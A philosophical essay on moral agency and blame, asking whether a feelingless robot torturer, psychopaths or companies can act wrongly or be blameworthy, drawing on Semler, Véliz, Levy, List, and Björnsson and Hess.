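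Rodogno, whom Semler discusses, thinks we can't fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without experiencing moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But he thinks she couldn't grasp the connection between certain colours and feelings of calm or happiness, because it depends on how the colours look. Semler objects that she would still have the concept of red, and could learn that blue calms people and what happens in their brains when it does.

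Semler also mentions Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything about the physical world but lives in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, and Semler says they take it for granted that she had the concept of red all along. The example may help Semler less than she suggests, because many people think Mary does learn something, namely what red looks like. If so, a robot that knew every physical fact about pain would still not know what pain feels like, and Véliz could say that this feeling is what makes pain matter.

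On Semler's account, responding to moral reasons involves noticing what is morally relevant, counting it as a reason, and being able to act differently because of it. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander, or a slower one that won't hurt anybody. He has to notice that the bystander would get hurt, count this against the quick route, and be able to choose the slower one because of it. Someone who is bad at reading faces might have trouble noticing that another person is in pain, even though he knows that causing pain is a reason not to do something.

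Our own feelings are often part of how we notice that people are in pain. But we can also be told, and Semler thinks it matters only that we find out, not how. A machine might recognise pain from what was happening in a person's brain. Véliz says that an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason. Semler accepts that people often feel it, but we also weigh things up coolly, and sometimes we have to do the right thing in spite of our feelings. If we discovered that someone had made a series of apparently thoughtful moral decisions without any feelings influencing her, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons. That seems right, although we would probably assume that she had feelings at other times.

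### What it takes to understand that something is wrong

Someone could recognise moral reasons, weigh them correctly and act on them by following a moral rulebook, yet have no idea why the rules are what they are. In a footnote, Semler suggests thinking of this as a moral version of the Chinese room, in which the man responds to moral reasons but lacks moral understanding. The comparison is a little loose, because Searle's man can't read the symbols. If someone passed him a description of Aleks's choice in Chinese, he wouldn't know that anyone was in danger, so he couldn't treat the danger as a reason. A man who could read the description, and looked up how much weight to give an injured bystander, would be closer to what she means.

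Semler explains what such a man is missing by using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills considers necessary for understanding why something is so. Suppose a girl understands why it is wrong to read her brother's diary. She can follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong and explain it in her own words. She can work out that it is wrong from the facts that make it wrong, and she can say why it is wrong when told only that it is. She can also reason in both these ways about a similar case, such as reading his letters. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires experience, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply concepts in new situations.

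Searle could reply that a good enough rulebook would let his room produce all the same explanations without understanding any of them. If having Hills's abilities just means producing the right words, the room has them too. So Semler's robot must mean what it says, and for that it needs beliefs. If Searle is right that running a program is never enough to give a machine beliefs, Semler's philosophers would have to give the robot beliefs some other way. But she could still be right that they wouldn't also have to make it conscious.

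Experience can deepen understanding. Cillian might understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but Semler points out that he could already have understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal himself. She also doubts that our own experiences help us much in understanding others. Even if Mel has been sad, she may not understand depression, and a depressed person could reasonably criticise her for implying that she did. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

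Semler acknowledges that everyone in these examples has felt something, so Véliz can reply that they build on a small amount of experience the robot would lack. Semler asks why that small amount should make such a difference. If sadness doesn't teach Mel what depression is like, it isn't obvious how a stubbed toe could teach anyone about torture. But she admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative, and that her argument isn't definitive. She thinks it is up to her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough.

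### Whether the robot could care

Semler argues that moral motivation is possible without feelings, in response to the objection that the robot might understand morality but have no motive to act on it. She accepts that feelings do a lot to motivate people, since we often enjoy helping others and feel guilty when we don't. But she argues that if people acted only to get pleasant feelings and avoid unpleasant ones, every good deed would be selfish, and most philosophers reject that view. Kantians, for example, think we should follow the moral law whatever we feel.

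But Véliz doesn't have to think people are selfish. A mother who pulls her child out of a fire may be thinking only of the child, yet she might not care about the child at all if she were incapable of feeling. Her motive could depend on her feelings without being about them. So Semler's argument doesn't rule out Véliz's view.

Semler's better reply is that the robot could still want other people to be well off. It could act for their sake without imagining how they felt and being moved by that. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no enjoyment from serving its own interests. This reply assumes that a being without feelings can have desires. Both sides appeal to Hume on this point. Véliz draws on his view that we need sentiment to move us to act morally. Semler points out that on the Humean account popular today, a desire is whatever works with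 belief to produce action, with or without a feeling. If desire does require feeling, Semler's robot can't want anything, and she offers no other source of motivation.

Someone might also object that the robot isn't truly a moral agent, because perhaps only conscious intentional actions really come from the agent. Semler replies that the objector would have to explain what makes such actions special, and might end up excluding everything people do without thinking. That would be a bad result, because a driver who cuts in front of cyclists out of habit, without noticing that he does it, is usually to blame.

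Another version of the objection is that the felt part of a concept like pain is the most important part. Semler asks why the robot should need the felt part if it can apply the concept correctly, and why having the concept of pain should require experience when having the concept of democracy doesn't. The second question is easy to answer, because pain is a feeling and democracy isn't.

Semler doesn't expect to convince everyone. Some theories of responsibility, including Strawson's, give emotions a central place, and she says that people who hold these theories may see her argument as further support for them. But much of the emotion in Strawson's account is felt by the person who was hurt, and a victim can resent a robot even if it feels nothing. Semler also offers a weaker conclusion, that anyone who still thinks the robot lacks something must explain why it doesn't properly meet her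 four requirements or name another requirement that it fails.

A quicker argument against Véliz is that we blame companies, although a company has no feelings of its own. On a view like Dennett's, a company can still have intentions, and so could a complicated algorithm. Semler doesn't rely on this argument, partly because a company is made up of people who do have feelings. The argument also doesn't answer Véliz's main point, since a chess program might have intentions in this sense and still understand nothing about pain.

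### Acting wrongly without being responsible

Suppose Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did anything wrong, and whether he is responsible for it, depend on whether Tommy is a man, a giraffe or a gust of wind. Semler (2025) treats wrongdoing and responsibility as separate questions in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*. She calls a being a deontic moral agent if its actions can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent if it can also be to blame for them.

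We already make this distinction in particular cases. If someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog, Kanav isn't to blame, but stealing the dog is still wrong. Semler thinks some beings are always in a similar position. One is Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who kills animals and later a person without meaning to. He has some idea that he has done wrong but doesn't understand enough to be responsible. Children are another example, and some psychopaths may be too.

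Semler uses a made-up child called Suzie, who punches a classmate, to answer a possible objection that we tell children they have acted wrongly only to teach them. We can say that the punch was wrong even though Suzie doesn't exist and nobody is trying to teach her anything.

On this account, a being can act wrongly only if it is capable of intentional action and has moral concepts. A patch of ice that makes a pedestrian slip doesn't act at all, and a lion that kills a gazelle has no concept of wrongness. To be responsible, a being must also be able to understand and respond to moral reasons. Semler says it would be implausible to call an action morally wrong if the agent lacked mentality. So the torture robot, besides being blameless, has done nothing wrong, though somebody else may have. In one of her examples, a giraffe put in charge of a bank's security takes money from the bank. The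 giraffe does nothing wrong, but the manager who gave it the job does.

A machine could also be in Lennie's position. It might believe that it was hurting someone and have a vague idea that this was wrong, without understanding why. Semler would say that the machine acted wrongly but wasn't to blame, and that nobody might be responsible for the wrong. Véliz would presumably disagree, because she holds that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions. But most parents seem to agree with Semler, since they will tell a small child that hitting his sister was wrong but not hold him fully responsible.

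Semler argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so can't even act wrongly. She also thinks a machine could be fully responsible yet unfit for some roles in moral life because it isn't conscious.

### A torturer who has never felt pain

Imagine a robot torturer that has everything on Semler's list but has never felt pain or anything else. It has read every medical textbook and thousands of survivors' accounts. It can tell from its victim's face and nerves how much each injury hurts him. It knows that he is desperate for the torture to stop and that he will have nightmares for years. It also knows that torture is wrong and can explain why. It could stop, but it carries on because it wants him to suffer.

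Semler's account implies that this robot is blameworthy, since it recognises excellent reasons to stop and ignores them. Her own example is milder. A zombie has harmed someone, knows that it was wrong, can explain why and might offer to compensate the victim. Semler doesn't see why we should excuse the zombie just because it has never felt what it is like to be harmed.

Véliz regards the torturer, which feels nothing, as a dangerous machine, and blames only the people who made or released it. She would say that it doesn't understand what it is doing to its victim, because it knows that pain is bad only in the way that someone who has never tasted anything might know that a wine is good.

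Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them became a torturer, hardly anyone would think this excused him. Véliz could explain why, because the torturer would still know what it was like to be frightened or miserable. Now suppose that the robot's makers once gave it the capacity to feel, shocked it once, then permanently removed that capacity and changed nothing else. It would be very strange if that one shock made the robot a murderer when it killed someone, while without the shock it would have been no more to blame than a hurricane.

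Véliz could say that one shock isn't enough, since she suggests that moral emotions may require a certain level of sensitivity to pain and pleasure. But then the robot's real problem is that it can't feel anything for its victim now, which has more to do with caring about his pain than with knowing about it.

Suppose instead that the makers let the robot feel pain for the first time while it is working, and it is so horrified that it drops its tools. We would naturally say that it had finally understood what it was doing. Semler could reply that it had only acquired a stronger motive. A smoker may know the risks well and quit only when he sees a scan of his own lungs, and we don't usually say that he was ignorant until then. Véliz could answer that the smoker already knew what it was like to be ill and afraid.

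If the robot learned how much pain hurts, it might also keep hurting its victim. It wants the victim to suffer, so it might conclude that it was succeeding. Human torturers know what pain feels like, and this doesn't stop them. Ignorance is a weak excuse for someone who would have done the same thing more eagerly if he had known more. Semler therefore seems to have the stronger argument about knowledge.

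Véliz has a stronger case about ill will. The robot's desire to hurt people guides what it does, but, as Searle's defenders could point out, nothing can please or disappoint the robot. Its victims have every reason to resent it if malice is just a desire to hurt people that guides action. But if malice requires that the victim's suffering matter to the torturer, as it does to a human sadist, the robot has no malice, however much it knows about pain.

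## Psychopaths, who feel but lack guilt and empathy

Among human beings, psychopaths come closest to a torturer who feels nothing. A psychopath can feel boredom, enjoyment and pain, but he feels little for the people he hurts and little guilt afterwards. If this excuses him, a robot with no feelings at all seems to have an even better excuse. If he is to blame anyway, guilt and empathy aren't necessary for being blameworthy, though other feelings might be.

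### What psychopaths feel

In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair lists callousness, a reduced capacity for remorse, superficial charm, a tendency to get bored and poor control over one's behaviour among the traits of psychopathy. Researchers usually diagnose it with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. They disagree about whether psychopaths are a distinct group or people at the far end of a scale. Many experiments use students or other members of the public who vary in how many psychopathic traits they have, so the results may not apply to a murderer in prison.

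Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. A man who cheats lonely widows needs cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would probably make him worse at cheating them. Psychopaths mainly lack affective empathy, and the evidence on whether they also lack cognitive empathy is more mixed. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a study in which people with more of the emotional and interpersonal traits of psychopathy had weaker brain responses to other people's pain.

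Psychopaths feel pain. According to Novelli's workshop paper on the moral standing of AI, *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, they react much less than other people to the threat of an electric shock, but they still dislike shocks. They may experience fear differently from other people. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) quotes a rapist who agreed that his victims were frightened but said he didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". If we understand other people's suffering through our own, as Véliz thinks, this man may not have understood the terror he caused, though he could still have known that his victims wanted him to stop.

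One prisoner in Hare's interviews said he felt remorse for a murder but, when pressed, said he didn't "feel bad inside about it". Another talked about how much he cared for his overworked mother, but also said he was going to spend the money he had stolen from her on a party. Novelli thinks psychopaths misuse moral words because they lack the feelings that go with them. These two might also have been lying, since prisoners have good reasons to claim remorse.

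### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas

A man could know that hitting people is against the rules without seeing that it is wrong in a different way from wearing pyjamas to school. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children see this difference, using what is now called the moral/conventional task. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, the experimenter tells a story in which, say, one child hits another, and asks whether this was wrong and why. She then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school. By age four, most children say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

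In 1995 Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all held on charges of murder or manslaughter. Half of his eight playground stories were about moral wrongs and half were about broken conventions. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths treated both kinds of wrong the same way. Blair thought this was because psychopaths don't empathise with victims, so they don't see suffering as a reason in itself not to hurt people and have only the rules to go on. Two years later he reported similar results for children with psychopathic tendencies.

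But the psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list would be fine, even if the teacher allowed it. If this explanation were right and they thought hitting was only against the rules, they should have said that it would be fine with the teacher's permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed so that they would get out sooner. Levy notes that the answers could also mean that they saw every rule as a moral one. If Blair was right, his evidence about what psychopaths understand comes from ten people whom he suspected of hiding their real opinions.

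### Later experiments

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. The prisoners had to say which half, so they couldn't look reformed by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but their IQs and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

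Levy objects that this changed what the task measured. Blair had asked offenders for their own opinions, whereas these prisoners could succeed by predicting other people's. An anthropologist can predict which acts the people she studies will condemn without condemning those acts herself. The prisoners were also helped by knowing that exactly half the acts belonged in each group. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, as we might expect if they were working out how other people use the word "wrong". Prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse.

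These are good reasons to doubt that the prisoners understood morality as most people do. But they don't re-establish Blair's result, and they don't contradict Aharoni and colleagues, who claimed only that nobody had yet proved psychopaths ignorant of right and wrong.

The task may not be a good test of moral understanding. Boxers can permit each other to throw punches, although hitting people is usually a moral matter. Levy adds that pinching someone is probably less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites an experiment by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which normal children stopped distinguishing moral wrongs from conventional ones when the two seemed equally serious.

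Researchers using other tests have not found much wrong with psychopaths' moral judgement either. In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used the moral/conventional task and five other methods, and concluded that any deficits seemed subtle. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, that did not use the moral/conventional task. In some, participants ranked reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. In others, they responded to dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five people.

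Marshall and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. This may be an overestimate, since the average correlation in unpublished studies was only 0.03. They also counted willingness to kill one person to save five as the abnormal answer in moral dilemmas, though many moral philosophers would defend that answer.

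Psychopaths do seem to be less concerned about harm. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders about five kinds of moral concern. According to Levy, those who were more psychopathic scored lower on harm and fairness but normally or nearly normally on authority, loyalty and purity. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, suspected that people can answer the usual dilemmas by applying abstract principles. When they asked separately about frightening people and injuring them, psychopathic traits mainly affected the answers about fear, which fits what the rapist told Hare.

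Some researchers think that psychopaths know right from wrong and simply don't care. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle, Mancini and colleagues (2013) studied 102 students and found that those with more psychopathic traits differed from the rest in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. But in a study of American online workers described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. Still, on the whole, psychopaths seem to know roughly what other people consider wrong, though it is less clear that they understand why.

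### The case for excusing psychopaths

In 2007 Levy argued from Blair's results that psychopaths see hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking. If so, they are much less to blame than other people who do the same things, and perhaps not to blame at all. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols replied that we do blame people for breaking conventional rules. Heidi Maibom thinks knowing that there are rules, and penalties for breaking them, is enough to make psychopaths blameworthy. But this would at most justify blaming a psychopath for breaking a rule, and we normally blame murderers for something much worse. Levy adds that many conventions matter because other people rely on them, so someone who can't see why upsetting people matters won't fully understand what is wrong with jumping a queue either.

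Levy's 2013 argument depends less on the experiments. He thinks the blame an act deserves depends partly on what the person intended and which reasons he knowingly ignored. Suppose a psychopath lives in a society that approves of slavery, and he doesn't bother to help his neighbours hunt for an escaped slave. They think he has broken an important moral rule, but he hasn't ignored any real moral reason. Levy thinks that when the same man breaks a rule against violence, the situation looks no different to him, so he doesn't deserve full blame for that either.

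The two situations do look different in one way, because in the second someone is in front of him begging him to stop. Levy accepts that a psychopath may know he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but replies that the psychopath doesn't ignore it as a moral reason, because he has never seen it as one. The main dispute is whether this excuses him.

Levy also argues that many psychopaths don't properly understand what a person is. Most of us can relive our past and imagine ourselves in the future, which psychologists call mental time travel. Psychopaths seem to be bad at this. One prisoner told interviewers he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he wasn't qualified for any of them. Levy thinks someone with so little grasp of his own future can't appreciate that killing a man puts an end to that man's plans. He mentions a psychopath who felt no worse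 about his victims than about squashing a bug.

Levy admits that this excuse may not apply to more successful psychopaths, who can follow a plan for years. It may not apply to all the others either. His own examples include a man who conned and robbed elderly women and thought that they "got their money's worth". Knowing what a woman hopes to do with her savings makes it easier to cheat her out of them, so this man may have understood his victims' plans. Levy concludes that many psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, and that some may deserve none.

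Shoemaker also thinks psychopaths should be excused, but he doubts that Blair's experiments show this. He argues that their emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons, and therefore not criminally responsible. But "insensitive" could describe either a deaf man who doesn't hear a cry for help or a callous man who hears it and walks on. Only the deaf man has an excuse, and the experiments don't show which of them a psychopath is more like.

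Gary Watson takes a middle position in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011). He thinks a psychopath's cruelty is his own, so we can call him vicious and mean it as a criticism. But holding someone accountable involves making a demand of them, and Watson thinks this makes sense only if they can recognise that other people are entitled to make demands. He thinks psychopaths can't recognise this. On this view, Hare's rapist is a cruel man, but there is no point in expecting him to answer to his victims.

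### Contempt for the victim

Other philosophers think a psychopath's disregard for people is what we should blame him for. Psychopaths are unusually willing to hurt people in cold blood to get what they want. Suppose one of them tortures a man to get the code to his safe. He knows that it hurts and that the man is desperate for it to stop, but he carries on because he doesn't think the man's suffering matters. Matthew Talbert argues that someone like this can show contempt for his victim even if he cannot see what is wrong with his actions. If blame is a response to the quality of a person's will, the victim has good reason to resent him for that contempt.

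Levy would say that real contempt requires knowing what one is dismissing. A lion has no contempt for the gazelle it kills, because it has no view about whether the gazelle's suffering matters. But a psychopath can consider whether his victim's suffering matters and decide that it doesn't, which seems to be enough for contempt. Levy could still be right that the psychopath deserves less blame, since it may be unfair to blame him as much as someone who could have known better. But the victim could resent him without making the mistake of someone who resents a lion.

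### Kennett's argument from autism

Even if psychopaths have an excuse, it may not be their lack of empathy. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have argued that psychopathic offenders are not moral agents, but Kennett doesn't think lack of empathy is the reason. In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), she compares psychopaths with autistic people, who she says also have serious difficulties with empathy. Yet many autistic people are very conscientious. They may have to reason explicitly about what other people would notice immediately, but they want to do the right thing. Kennett concludes that a moral agent needs to care about acting on reasons, as Kant thought, but doesn't need empathy. Psychopaths lack this concern, and often neglect even their own long-term interests.

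Blair's results fit part of this argument. In 1996 he gave autistic children the moral/conventional task, and they distinguished moral wrongs from conventional ones as other children do.

The main criticism of Kennett is that she misdescribes autistic people's empathy. They may have trouble with cognitive empathy, such as telling that someone is upset, but many have intact affective empathy and care a great deal once they know. This is roughly the reverse of psychopathy. The comparison would then count against Kennett, because the people who are clearly moral agents would be the ones with affective empathy. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, adds that the difficulty is mutual, since people who aren't autistic are often bad at understanding those who are.

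Kennett may still be right that reasoning can take the place that empathy has in most people. To show this, she would need examples of people who feel nothing in response to others' distress but still treat them well because they think they should. Such people may well exist, but autistic people in general are not an example. Even people like this would have other feelings, so they would not show that a machine with no feelings could be a moral agent.

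### What carries over to the robot

A psychopath who hurts someone believes he is doing so, has his own reasons for it, and knows what pain feels like. If he still doesn't deserve full blame, it is very hard to see how the torture robot could deserve any, since on Searle's view it has no beliefs, aims or pain. On Watson's view, we could not even call the robot cruel, because it has no will that could be cruel.

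But excusing psychopaths wouldn't excuse every robot. On Semler's account, a robot could feel nothing and still understand why torture is wrong. If psychopaths are excused because they don't understand this, the robot wouldn't share their excuse and could be more to blame than they are. Véliz would deny that such a robot is possible.

If psychopaths are blameworthy, it doesn't follow that the torture robot is. We would blame a psychopath because he knows what he is doing, chooses to do it and has contempt for his victim, and the robot does none of these things. Nor is it indifferent to the victim's screams in the way he is, though it may look like a psychopath when it carries on through them.

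Psychopaths cannot settle the disagreement between Véliz and Semler either. Véliz can blame psychopaths without giving up her view, because they have felt pain. To test her view on a human, we would need someone who had never felt anything, and no such person is available.

Novelli hoped that psychopaths could at least help us tell whether a machine has feelings. If psychopaths misuse moral words because they lack the right feelings, he argued, then a machine's using these words well would be some evidence that it had those feelings. The Google chatbot he discussed did very badly. When someone asked it what was immoral, it replied "the fact that you have a child". Today's language models discuss morality fluently, so they would do much better on his test. But their fluency could be explained just as well by their having learned from a vast amount of writing by people who do have feelings.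 Levy's objection about the prisoners also applies to them, since a model could learn to predict what people call wrong without believing that anything is wrong.

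## Companies, which are blamed but have no feelings of their own

A company doesn't seem to feel anything beyond what its staff feel. Joel Bakan argued in 2004 that many corporations fit the profile of a psychopath, as Björnsson and Hess (2017) note in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, but even psychopaths get bored and dislike electric shocks. People still blame companies. They boycott them, sign petitions against them and get angrier when a company refuses to apologise. Unless these people are mistaken, something can be blameworthy without having any experiences of its own, and perhaps a machine can too.

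Companies might have experiences. Some people in surveys credit them with feelings, though they may be thinking of the staff. List (2021) gives a reason for doubt in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the evidence from neuroscience suggests that consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information as the mammalian cortex does, with massive internal feedback. A company's memos and meetings don't integrate information in this way.

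### A court that disagrees with its judges

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can have beliefs and aims that its members lack. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives the example of three judges deciding whether to grant a defendant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

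| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote on it directly, but not if they vote on the other two questions and apply the law to the results. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't. So a court that wants consistent views may have to adopt a view that most of its judges reject.

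A group can even adopt a view that all its members reject. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives the example of a court with three judges, where a defendant is liable if and only if he did a particular act, his contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge thinks that a different one of these conditions fails and that the other two hold, so each condition is upheld by two votes to one. If the court bases its verdict on these votes, it finds the defendant liable, although no judge thinks he is.

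List and Pettit define an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on the two together. The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was "plainly metaphorical". He argued that saying the working class is determined to resist a law only means that most workers are. List agrees that the working class is probably too loosely organised to be an agent, but he thinks firms and states can be agents. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, which is the same sort of reason we have for believing in gravity.

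Whether we need to attribute beliefs to groups is open to dispute. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks whether group agency is just a fiction. In the contract case, any judge who foresaw the verdict could prevent it by voting against a condition she believed was met. Someone who thought of the court as a single mind would miss this, because what one judge wanted explains the outcome. But judges sometimes vote honestly, and then the court gives a verdict that none of them would have given alone.

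### When a group can be to blame

A thermostat is a minimal agent on this definition, so being an agent can't be enough for blame. List adapts three further conditions from his work with Pettit. A group is fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and has control over its choices. These are close to the traditional conditions of control and knowledge, with a capacity for moral judgement added, and they don't include experience. List thinks that some companies qualify. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, they gather information at least as well as individuals do, and their boards can consider a safer plan and reject it.

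Pettit's example of a group that deserved blame is the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company had terrible safety standards, and according to one commentator it was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks blaming the company itself could fill this gap.

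List adds that the gap doesn't prove the company was responsible. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly anyone is to blame, but that doesn't justify blaming the hurricane. To hold the company responsible, we first have to show that it met the three conditions. If it didn't, List says, nobody should have allowed it to run ferries.

We can blame the company and still blame people for their part in what it did. On List's view, people share responsibility if they knowingly and willingly carried out its decisions, authorised them or designed the organisation that made them. For example, each judge in the contract case can truthfully tell the defendant that she thought he should win. But if the judges all agreed to a procedure that they knew could produce a verdict none of them agreed with, he has a complaint against them as well as the court.

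### Guilt that nobody feels

Some philosophers, including Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School, think it makes sense to blame only those who can feel guilty. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that companies are not blameworthy because guilt requires feelings and companies have none. She doesn't think this gives companies permission to do wrong.

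Björnsson and Hess argue that if a company can have beliefs and aims, it can also have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, a state that does what guilt must do in a moral agent. They imagine Acme, a small chemical manufacturer. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river, and a quick investigation suggests this may be true. Acme's board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant, gives money to environmental causes and starts assessing the damage in order to clean it up. Its staff become more careful about the environment, even without instructions. Later the consultant finds that B-Corp polluted the river and tried to shift the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies and considers how to retaliate, which is its equivalent of indignation.

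All of this can happen without any of the staff feeling guilty. They may privately think the accusation is false and still do what the company's position requires because it is their job.

A cynic might say that Acme apologised to protect its sales. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may have a policy of apologising and paying compensation whenever it has harmed people, and may follow that policy even when this is expensive. It may have first adopted the policy to help its image, but humans may also have evolved to take responsibility because it was useful to them, and this doesn't make every human apology insincere.

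It is harder to answer the objection that guilt nobody feels isn't guilt. Björnsson and Hess don't insist on calling it guilt. They say that guilt matters to moral agency because it keeps our attention on what we did and gives us a motive to put it right. If policies, training and promotions can do this for a company, they think a feeling would add nothing. They also consider the idea that guilt ought to hurt. They say that a company in Acme's position suffers a disruptive conflict between its new values and its old habits, and that this can satisfy our desire to see a wrongdoer suffer just as well as pain can. This is hard to believe, because people who live by the river and want Acme to suffer would get little satisfaction from hearing that its purchasing policy was inconsistent with its environmental policy. They might be pleased to hear that the directors were losing sleep, but then the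 directors would be suffering rather than Acme.

But Björnsson and Hess don't need that claim, because they also deny that guilt must be painful. And if we could blame only those who can feel guilt, we would have to excuse psychopaths who can't, however much contempt they had for their victims.

In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) argues that both sides are partly right, because companies can produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities needed to be appropriate targets of angry blame. He thinks this is a paradox only if there is just one kind of responsibility. This resembles Watson's view that we can call a psychopath cruel without expecting him to answer for it.

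### From companies to machines

List thinks of a company as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is people. If he is right, we already hold artificial intelligence responsible whenever we blame a company. In 2021 he saw no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet his three conditions, though he didn't claim that any did. A system might, for instance, learn to make moral judgements from a large collection of examples, as other systems learn to read chest X-rays.

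List thinks a machine could be responsible without being even potentially conscious, but that it would have to be at least potentially conscious to matter morally for its own sake. So we might justly blame a machine and still not wrong it by switching it off. He wants regulators to let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems meet his conditions or somebody else takes on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too much of a burden, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

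The torture robot could well be an agent by List's standards. If a thermostat can represent the temperature of a room, a robot whose arm follows its victim can presumably represent where he is. But List would not hold the robot responsible just for being an agent, because animals are agents too and can't judge that anything is wrong. A robot that could also discuss whether torture was wrong would be a harder case. List thinks a machine would have to be what Pettit calls "conversable" to be a full moral agent, meaning that we could challenge it with reasons. Searle would reply that a good conversation doesn't show that a robot judges anything to be wrong.

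Björnsson and Hess would disagree with Searle in a different way. They claim only that Acme has states that function as beliefs do in a moral agent, not that it has beliefs in the full sense, and they think its actions can express something analogous to ill will. If an analogue is enough for blame, a robot could be blameworthy even though Searle was right that it had no real beliefs or malice. The argument against blaming the robot assumed that ill will requires mental states. If Björnsson and Hess are right, we would also have to show that nothing in the robot played the same role.

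### The people inside

But real companies are full of conscious people, as Semler notes. Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness could therefore say that a company is a moral agent only because conscious people make it one. Unlike the man inside the torture robot, who sees only shapes, Acme's directors know what a river is when they read that the river is polluted, and they know that people may get ill from drinking the water.

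LeBar (2019) points out that, by Björnsson and Hess's own standard, the company itself must have the properties of a moral agent, and it isn't enough for its members to have them. Yet Björnsson and Hess rely on the members when they answer Michael McKenna, who doubts that actual companies are sensitive to enough reasons to be morally responsible. They reply that a company can make extensive use of human thinking and still have a mind of its own. For example, Acme can hire people who are good at noticing moral problems. This reply is reasonable for a company, but the torture robot has no such people to rely on.

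List considers a similar worry, that a company may respond to reasons only because its members do. He answers that how the company does this doesn't matter as long as it does, but he accepts that a machine would need another way. So companies show that a group can respond to reasons when its members do, but not that something can when none of its parts understands any reasons.

Blaming a company is sometimes shorthand for blaming people. If the chief executive ordered the staff to dump chemicals in the river and they all knew what they were doing, "Acme is to blame" may mean only that the chief executive and the staff are to blame. In other cases it is harder to find the right people. Björnsson and Hess describe a board of environmentalists who vote for a harmful plan because their subordinates had already discarded the greener options. The directors didn't know there was a better plan. The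 subordinates may each have discarded one option for a sensible reason, so that nobody was guilty of more than a little carelessness. Anyone angry with the company is then angry mostly about how it makes decisions.

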